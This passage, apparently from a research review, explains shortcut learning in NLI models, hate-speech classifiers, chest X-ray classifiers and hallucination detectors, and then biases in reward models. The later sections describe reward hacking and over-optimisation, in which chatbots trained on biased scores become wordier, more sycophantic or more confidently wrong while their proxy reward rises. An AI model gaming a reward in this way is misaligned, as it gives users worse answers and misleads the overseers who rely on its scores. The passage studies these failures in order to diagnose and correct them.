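Difficulty accounts for some of this. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample of HANS right, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so people find HANS harder too. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS (75% and 77%), while the models' errors were almost all in one half. Most of the models were also capable of the task, since all but the one that ignores word order did very well when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. These results are from 2019 and the models are obsolete, so they don't show how often current language models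 make the same mistake.

### Hate without the usual words

Hateful posts are a small share of online posts, so a random sample contains few of them. Developers often use *keyword sampling* instead, which means searching for posts that contain words from a list, such as slurs, and labelling the results. Suppose that 40 of 100 hateful posts contain a listed word. The other 60 never reach a labeller, so they are missing from both the training set and the test set. A classifier could then find every hateful post in its test set but only 40% of those on the platform.

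What the model learns also depends on where the harmless examples come from. If the developer draws them at random from all posts, few will contain a listed word, so the words become an excellent cue for hate. If they come from the same search as the hateful examples, they contain the words too, and the words are far less useful as a cue. Even then, the training data includes no hate expressed without those words.

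Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test for gaps of this kind. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. After interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, they wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 sets. Eighteen sets contain hate expressed in different ways, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones.

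They tested four systems between December 2020 and January 2021. Two were copies of BERT, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets, and two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly in seven of the sets.

| Test cases | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
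|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: open expression of hatred | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hateful: implicit derogation | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hateful: uses a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Hateful: spaces between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Harmless: slur reclaimed by the group | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless: negated hateful statement | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
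| Harmless: quotes hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Only SiftNinja found hate with slurs more easily than any other kind, as a system that simply looked for slurs would. It found half of the hate with slurs and none of the implicit hate, and it flagged most reclaimed slurs. The other three systems in this test did better on implicit hate than on hate with slurs, so the absence of a slur doesn't explain why they missed hate.

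A different cue, a group's name together with openly hostile words, fits those three better. Implicit derogation, such as a remark that a group belongs in a zoo, contains the group's name but no hostile word. A sentence that calls somebody a slur usually lacks the group's ordinary name. The harmless sentences the systems wrongly flagged often contain both, as in a statement that no member of some group deserves to die. This explanation is only a conjecture, because the test cases were not designed to separate the two parts of the cue. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models are too sensitive to certain keywords in at least some contexts, but they add that HateCheck gives only indirect evidence about causes.

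Ambiguous test labels probably don't explain the misses. At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the original cases, and Röttger and colleagues removed the rest. Difficulty also seems unlikely to explain why classifiers miss hateful text with spaces between the letters, since any reader of English can understand it.

In their most controlled comparison, Röttger and colleagues repeated 421 sentences for seven groups, changing only the group's name. The BERT model trained on the smaller collection got 35% right when the sentences were about women and between 69% and 74% for the other groups. The one trained on the larger collection did worst on disabled people, at 37%. Perspective scored about 80% for every group. Since the sentences are otherwise identical, the gaps must come from how the models treat the names. The training data may have contained little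 hate against women and disabled people, or the labellers may not have marked it as hateful. Labellers of the smaller collection could mark a tweet as "offensive" instead of "hateful", and Röttger and colleagues counted offensive tweets as non-hateful. If labellers often marked sexist tweets as offensive, the model's errors came from labels that it had learned correctly.

The scores in the table are almost six years old, and moderation systems have changed since then. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the test to ten languages. It left out the reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used that version to test a general-purpose chatbot.

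### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. An image taken after treatment therefore tends to show both the disease and the drain.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and measured the classifier's AUC separately for collapsed lungs with and without one. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random member of the category a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5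 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, meaning that a class contains unlabelled subgroups and the model does much worse on some of them than on others. Here it does worse on untreated pneumothoraxes, which a hospital would mainly want it to find because they can kill, whereas treated ones are usually harmless.

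These figures don't prove that the classifier missed these cases because they lacked a drain. Doctors may leave a small collapse undrained, so the undrained cases could be harder to see. To separate the two explanations, researchers also have to look at patients with a drain and no collapsed lung.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard network, DenseNet, on images from CheXpert, another public collection. In the training set, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. The network reached an AUC of 0.995 on a test set where every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. The AUC fell to 0.226 on a test set where this was reversed, which means that a patient with a drain but no collapsed lung usually outscored a patient with a collapsed lung but no drain. Faint signs, rare cases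 or random labelling errors would pull the AUC towards 0.5, but an AUC far below 0.5 requires the model to follow a misleading cue.

The network had also learned some real signs of the disease. If the two classes are equally large, a drained patient in the training set has a 75% chance of a collapsed lung, or odds of 3 to 1, and an undrained patient has odds of 1 to 3. Kina and Petersen's correction removes this head start. Suppose that a drained patient without the disease scores 0.6 and an undrained patient with it scores 0.4. Dividing the first patient's odds by three and multiplying the second's by three changes the scores to 0.33 and 0.67, which puts the patients in the right order. In practice they fitted a separate correction for each group on validation data. It raised the AUC on the conflicting cases from 0.23 to 0.73, which would have been impossible if undrained collapses were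 invisible to the network. (It lowered the AUC on the agreeing cases to 0.73 as well, and it works only if somebody knows which patients have a drain.)

The figure of 0.226 probably exaggerates what happens in a hospital. The drain labels came from another classifier, and Kina and Petersen kept only the images on which that classifier was most confident. The test sets are also small. On a second collection, in which people had labelled the drains, the AUC was 0.991 when drain and disease were both present or both absent, and 0.496 when only one was present.

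Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Kina and Petersen also trained small classifiers on top of two pretrained medical image models, which scored between 0.88 and 0.90 when drain and disease agreed and between 0.57 and 0.64 when they conflicted. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with text. Five detected collapsed lungs better when the patients had drains, and the sixth was close to guessing. A single anecdote in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) shows the opposite error, accepting a non-member because of the cue. A model that explains its answers wrongly reported a collapsed lung and gave the chest drain as its evidence.

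In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap than the earlier 0.17 for MedCLIP, one of Sourget's six models. Simple classifiers trained on MedCLIP's internal features had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without, a gap of 0.028. However, they appear to have compared drained patients only with other drained patients, and undrained with undrained. Everyone in such a group has the same drain status, so drains cannot affect the ranking, and even a model that relied heavily on them could show a small gap. If the comparison was made this way, 0.028 is closer to an estimate of how much harder the undrained cases are, and difficulty would explain only a little of the 0.17 gap.

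That estimate is rough because the models differ and the drain labels are poor. For patients without a collapsed lung, the labels came from a classifier, which marked a surprisingly high 46% of the test images as showing a drain. Pedersen and colleagues also looked at five unusual images and found drains in three that the classifier had labelled "no drain".

Other evidence also suggests that classifiers miss these cases because the cue is missing, rather than because the cases are harder. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) studied a known gap in how well models detect collapsed lungs in male and female patients. The gap was significant when drains were distributed as they naturally occur, but not once the data were balanced for drains. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that first locates the lungs and then examines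 the most suspicious patches. It performed about equally well with and without drains, so the X-rays of undrained patients evidently contain enough information to find the disease.

### Falsehoods stated with confidence

Language models sometimes make plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Many hallucination detectors look for signs of uncertainty. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the model's words were according to its own predictions, and *entropy* measures how widely it spread probability over possible next words. Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Because these detectors use uncertainty as the cue, they can miss false statements that the model makes confidently and consistently.

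Most of these detectors use a cue that their designers chose, whereas the other classifiers learned theirs from labelled data. Such a detector misses confident falsehoods almost by definition, so the open questions are how common these falsehoods are and where they occur.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, argue that the false answers detectors miss occur where the training data contain strong associations. They invented 20,000 people with birthplaces, employers and other attributes, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of people from the training data and of people who were not in the dataset, whose names they made by changing the middle name in an existing entry. A good detector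 should accept the answers about the first group and flag those about the second.

When ρ was zero, some detectors worked well. As ρ rose to 0.9, all of them got worse and most became unreliable. They included a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, so the problem is not limited to detectors that measure uncertainty directly. The same thing happened in an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters after further training that included the invented people. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often as ρ increased, and larger models, up to about a billion parameters, did no better.

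Counting these answers as falsehoods is a problem because, at ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right for at least 90% of new people drawn from the same population, which would justify high confidence. The guesses count as false only because the people don't exist. The experiment measures whether a detector can distinguish a remembered fact from a good guess, which is useful to know, but finding errors is a different task.

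The same applies to the paper's theorem. It assumes two kinds of input, one where 99% of the labels agree and one where the labels are random. A method that generalises well gives outputs of about 0.98 in size (0.99 − 0.01) for new inputs of the first kind and near zero for the second. A detector that flags outputs below some threshold will therefore flag the second kind and accept the first. Of every 100 answers it accepts, about 99 are correct and one is an error it misses. The proof covers kernel methods, which very wide networks resemble, but not language models themselves.

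The tests on real questions avoid this objection because they compare answers with known facts. Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how strongly each model's usual answer was associated with the question. They took all the Wikipedia articles that mention either the names in the question or those in the answer, and calculated the share that mention both. One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The share for "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times the share for the same phrase and the right answer.

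The team sorted the questions into five groups by this measure and ran the detectors on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Detection worsened as the association grew stronger, and in the top group most detectors were barely better than chance. This is the paper's best evidence that detectors miss confident errors in practice. However, the groups may differ in other ways, and shared Wikipedia articles only approximate what a model learned in training.

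The evidence is weaker for the largest models tested, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. For these models, Wang and colleagues measured only stated confidence and how often ten answers agreed. Both rose with the strength of the association. The rise could be partly justified, since names that often appear together may also belong to correct answers. These measurements don't show how many of GPT-5's errors a detector would miss.

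### Rarity, difficulty and unreliable labels

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined two further sets of X-rays in which other causes mattered more than a missing cue. A model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, as one would expect if difficulty were the cause. It found 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. Rarity alone can't explain that lower rate, because subtrochanteric fractures made up only 5% and the model found 95.7% of them.

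The other set contains normal and abnormal X-rays of limbs, and here the model did better on a rare subgroup than on a common one. Metal hardware such as implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but the AUC for these was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43%, but its AUC was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of such images as abnormal, so the model had trained on many mislabeled examples.

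Rarity matters when there are too few exceptions to correct a shortcut, as was probably the case with the 128 pairs in MultiNLI that were exceptions.

Sometimes a model misses every member of a category, including those with the cue. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. Two, Qwen and HuatuoGPT, answered "no" for all 432 patients with a collapsed lung. The X-rays came from the same collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, where most such patients have a drain, so the absence of a drain cannot be the reason.

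The evidence that classifiers miss examples because a cue is missing is strongest for word overlap and chest drains, where researchers tested examples in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. The evidence is weaker for hate speech, because nobody has shown exactly which cue three of the four systems used. For false statements, detectors based on uncertainty clearly miss confident errors, but it is unclear what share of all errors are confident.

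The chest drain and the keyword list both result from earlier detection. A patient has a drain because a doctor has already found the collapsed lung, and a slur is on a list because people already recognise it as hateful. The category members that lack these cues therefore include those that nobody has caught yet, which are usually the ones people want a classifier to find.

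## What do reward models reward in place of quality?

A reward model has to recognise the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers ask people which answer they prefer and train the model to predict their choice. They then use its scores to train a chatbot, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the highest-scoring of several answers. A reward model that relies on a shortcut misses good answers that are short, plain or hedged, or that disagree with the user.

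### How a cue enters the score

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The predicted probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

P(*y*₁ over *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. This amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two answers, so easy features are learned sooner, as in the earlier examples.

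Whatever the two answers share cancels out, and any difference between them can be rewarded. Suppose the score includes a bonus *w* for answers that contain a list. Training raises *w* when only the chosen answer has a list and lowers it when only the rejected answer does. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When only one answer had a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. If the score depended only on whether an answer had a list, training would settle at σ(*w*) = 0.655, which gives *w* ≈ 0.64.

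This bonus is correct as a prediction, but it causes a problem when somebody uses the scores to choose between answers. When two answers are otherwise equally good, the model predicts that about two thirds of people would pick the list, but the list always has the higher score, so it is chosen every time. A plain answer wins only if its other merits are worth over 0.64 more than the list's.

If the longer answer is nearly always the more thorough one, more comparisons of the same kind may not separate length from thoroughness. The model may then reward a feature that merely accompanies what people liked, an error called *causal confusion*. Tien and colleagues (2023) studied this error in reward learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper among several works showing that different reward functions can fit the same preference data.

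### What raters like and what the model exaggerates

A reward model can give lists higher scores because people prefer them, or it can reward a feature that people don't care for. To tell these cases apart, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with human judges on five cues: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

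A language model made counterfactual pairs for each cue. It rewrote an answer to add the cue, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list, then rewrote the result to remove the cue. Both answers in each pair are rewrites, so traces of rewriting don't affect the comparison. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

The study tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five cues, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

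Raters liked lists, and the reward models favoured them about as often, disagreeing with the raters on only 12.6% of pairs. Whether this is a fault depends on how the designer defines a better answer. If it is the one people choose, lists are part of what makes it better. But if the better answer is the one that explains the matter best, the raters were themselves following a cue, and a model that reproduces their labels perfectly will still score good prose too low.

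For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the judges in more than half of the pairs, and favoured both far more often than the judges did. The preference for jargon seems to be a case of causal confusion. In the training data, when only one answer had jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon helped an answer less when it was the only difference. Probably, jargon in the training data had accompanied other merits, such as expertise, and the models learned to reward the jargon itself.

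Averaged over the five cues, the correlation between having more of the cue and winning was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the judges, so the judges slightly preferred the version with less of the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the cues as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of the judges', but that understates the difference because it ignores the opposite signs.

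These percentages don't show how large a difference in quality a cue can outweigh. If two responses differ only in that one is formatted as a list, any bonus for lists decides which scores higher, so a model with a tiny bonus and a model with a huge one would both prefer the list almost every time.

On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. Two judges flipping coins would disagree on 50%, so the models and people agreed only a little more often than chance about when to prefer flattery. The chatbots chose the flattering version much more often than people did, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs compared with about 50%.

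### Repair by added pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to fix the reward models by training them further on new data. They took pairs in which neither answer showed the cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice as the label. They mixed these with ordinary pairs from another source.

The reward models' average disagreement with the judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models' scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

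The two increases follow from how the pairs were made. The answer with the cue loses in every added pair, so the pairs teach the model to penalise the cue, when the designer wants it to ignore the cue. This training brings the model closer to the judges if it had overvalued the cue, but makes it undervalue the cue if it already matched them, as it did for lists. A developer who uses this repair therefore has to know beforehand which cues the model overvalues, and finding that out requires human judgements on controlled pairs.

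### Short answers that the model has to memorise

Length is the longest-studied of these cues. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) reported that answer length correlates with people's preferences in the usual training sets. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) cites that paper and later ones in which researchers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features, often without making the finished chatbot much worse.

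Verhoeven and colleagues looked for the pairs that reward models get wrong. They trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of a preference data set, so that each pair was present in 20 runs and absent from five. For each pair, they compared the average probability the model gave to the right choice in the runs that included the pair and in those that did not. A large gap means the model can get the pair right only by memorising it.

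The models generalised well to new pairs in which people had chosen the longer or more complex answer, but had to memorise pairs in which people had chosen the simpler one. In PRISM, a set of about 58,000 pairs with answers from 21 chatbots, the most heavily memorised group was pairs in which people preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised to answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal.

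These are the members without the cue, and the result resembles the geometric skew described earlier. The evidence is limited because five runs without a pair give only a rough estimate, and the analysis finds associations between features and errors without changing the features to see what happens. The traits that distinguished memorised pairs were also much harder to identify in the second data set, where both answers in a pair came from the same chatbot.

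### Length, hedging and agreement in stronger reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether it and other biases persist in five reward models. Three are from Skywork's second series, including one that led a prominent ranking of reward models at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older, weaker model built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

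One test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a version of the correct one padded to about 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should rank the padded version above the wrong solution as often as it does the short correct one.

For hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much less often it then beat a wrong answer stated plainly. For sycophancy, they had the user's message suggest a wrong answer and counted how often the model gave the highest score to an answer that agreed with it. They included only questions that the model got right without the suggestion.

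| Reward model | Prefers correct, short (%) | Prefers correct, padded (%) | Loss from hedging (points) | Agrees with a wrong user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward length. It can't distinguish a correct short solution from a wrong one, but it scores the padded solution higher most of the time. The other four models have the opposite bias, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers' efforts to remove the original one. Penalizing padding is reasonable, since a concise solution is better, but it becomes a shortcut when the penalty outweighs correctness. This is nearly the case for the AllenAI model, which scores the padded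 correct solution above the wrong one only slightly more often than chance.

The same four newer reward models still gave longer answers higher scores on a broad set of prompts, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Some of this preference may be deserved, because longer answers are often more complete. But a model can have a length bias in one direction on mathematics and in the other on conversation, and a single figure for length would hide this.

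All five models gave hedged answers lower scores. When both answers were wrong, they also scored the confident one higher. On one set of mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score in only 0.7% of cases. Training a chatbot on such scores rewards it for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

Fein and colleagues also report two biases that they believe to be new in reward models. The first is that accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the position of the correct option, strongly in DeBERTa and less so in most of the other models. The second is a sensitivity to the style of particular language models. For each text, they measured how much more probable it was under one language model than under a group of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for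 individual language models.

The style result is weak evidence of a shortcut, because an answer that resembles the output of a better language model may also be a better answer. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM strongly favoured the answers of certain chatbots, but people favoured many of the same chatbots. However, the reward models had to memorise the pairs in which a usually favoured chatbot lost, which suggests that they judged answers partly by which chatbot wrote them.

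### Which biases a linear correction removes

Fein and colleagues' correction works on the reward model's internal state. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, the vector **h**. To find the direction that stands for length, they average **h** over padded solutions, average it over short ones, subtract, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction **p**, and the correction removes the part of **h** that lies along it:

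**h**′ = **h** − (**p**·**h**)**p**

If the model computes its score as a weighted sum, **v**·**h**, the correction subtracts (**p**·**h**)(**v**·**p**). This cancels a fixed amount of score per unit of the cue and changes nothing else.

This worked well for length and hedging. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is also a success, because its earlier accuracy had depended on length and without that cue the model was close to chance. The average loss from hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Position bias shrank significantly in only some models. Removing the length, position and hedging biases together lowered accuracy on a broad benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%.

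Agreement with the user was hard to correct. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, a wrong suggestion originally misled the AllenAI model on 50.0% of the questions that it would otherwise have got right. The correction reduced this to 36.2%. But on questions that it would otherwise have got wrong, the correction also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped, from 82.6% to 37.2%. Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, and the direction for agreement evidently contains that information as well as the bias. Fein and colleagues expect style to be hard to correct for similar reasons, since it is mixed up with content and varies between prompts.

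### What selection does with a biased score

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. We can calculate exactly how much harm a biased score does in a small mathematical model.

Let an answer's quality *q* and its cue *c* be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is *q* + *bc*, where *b* is the bonus the reward model adds for each unit of the cue. The true value is *q* − *kc*, where *k* is the value the user loses for each unit of the cue. Let *E*(*n*) be the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for *n* = 16.

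The score has variance 1 + *b*², so the highest of *n* scores is on average √(1 + *b*²)·*E*(*n*). The covariance between the true value and the score is 1 − *kb*. An answer with score *s* therefore has an expected true value of (1 − *kb*)*s* / (1 + *b*²). Putting the two together,

expected true value of the best of *n* = (1 − *kb*)·*E*(*n*) / √(1 + *b*²)

The average answer has a value of 0. The table shows the gain from selection, in standard deviations of quality.

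| Bonus *b* | Cost *k* | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.03 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.90 |

Selection makes answers worse when *kb* exceeds 1, and stronger selection makes them worse still. Below that threshold, selecting by a biased score still improves the answers, but less than selecting by an unbiased one. Even a cue that does the user no harm reduces the gain. With *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 0, the best of 16 answers gains 1.58 instead of 1.77. The chosen answer also has 0.79 standard deviations more of the cue than the average answer, so a chatbot can become noticeably wordier while still improving.

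### Measured over-optimisation

In this model, the true value either rises or falls steadily with *n*. Measurements often show a rise followed by a fall, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised against those models. They measured the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence *K*, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-*n*, the usual formula is *K* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold reward first rose in proportion to √*K* and later declined.

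Such a curve can arise when the harm from a cue grows faster than the cue itself. For example, a few extra pages would ruin an answer that a few extra sentences would hardly affect. If the true value is *q* − *kc*², with *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the gain over an average answer is 1.10 for the best of 16, peaks at about 1.16 near *n* = 50, and drops to 0.97 for the best of 1,000.

A reward model can also give a high score to a rare bad answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a generator produces a good answer 49% of the time, a worse one 49% of the time, and a low-quality answer with a high score 2% of the time. Of the two common answers, the better one scores higher. But best-of-*n* sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers, selects the rare bad answer whenever it appears. The good answer's share rises from 49%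 to 88% at *n* = 5, then falls to 72% at *n* = 16 and 13% at *n* = 100. Developers who tested such a reward model on a few dozen typical answers could easily miss the problem.

Researchers disagree about whether the decline is inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says it is for a broad class of selection methods, citing work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025). But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same work as showing that, depending on the conditions, the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The formula above supports this more cautious account, since an imperfect score never causes a decline when *kb* is below 1. Whether the true reward declines depends on how the score's errors relate to the answers that selection favours.

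More preference data postpones the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data. Their reasoning is close to the derivation above. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than σ√(2*K*). For *n* = 16, *K* is 1.84 and this limit is 1.92σ, a little above the 1.77σ that a perfect score achieves. The limit on data arises because *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M* answers, and the expected maximum of *m* draws grows only as √(2 log *m*).

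To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They used each reward model to pick the best of *n* answers to each of 128 new prompts, with *n* up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any *n*. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so these results don't distinguish the two, though results for the larger models favoured the square root. If the square-root curve continues, matching the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

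Experiments with a gold model probably understate the harm that cues do. The gold model is itself a reward model, and if it overrates confident answers, selecting for confidence will look like an improvement. These experiments also assume that the labels are right on average. If the raters favour a cue, more labels from them will teach the reward model that bias more precisely.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that became less accurate as its proxy reward rose. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions with known answers fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger comparison of 320 questions before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. This doesn't prove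 that the proxy rewarded these features, but anyone who judged the answers by how lawyerly they looked would have thought they had improved.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

An obvious remedy, subtracting a penalty for the cue (such as a fixed number of points per word), can backfire when there are several cues. In the selection model, let the score be *q* + *b*₁*c*₁ + *b*₂*c*₂, with both bonuses equal to 1. The best of 16 answers then averages 1.02 standard deviations above the mean on quality and on each cue. If the developer removes the first bonus, quality and the second cue both rise to 1.25, because selection now acts on two quantities instead of three. The gain in quality means that removing a bonus often helps. But suppose the first cue is harmless and each unit of the second lowers an answer's true value by 1.5, so that true value is *q* − 1.5*c*₂. Removing the first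 bonus then lowers the expected true value from −0.51 to −0.62.

Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the table above. They applied a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy didn't change during training, so the penalty caused both changes.

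Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift in optimization pressure from length to confidence. When a chatbot has to be brief, dropping hedges both saves words and raises its score from the reward model. This explanation fits Fein and colleagues' results on hedging, but it may not account for the whole loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may also leave out useful intermediate steps.

In a separate analysis of 14,375 chatbot answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

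Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. A chatbot trained on the corrected scores will produce answers that are not in the set, and the new bias may appear only in those. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward model, by best-of-*n* or a short training run, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough of these measurements to show that the bias had gone.

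## How can an unknown shortcut be found?

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far by testing for cues they already suspected. McCoy and colleagues suspected word overlap, and Fein and colleagues suspected length, hedging and agreement. A developer with a new classifier may not suspect any particular cue.

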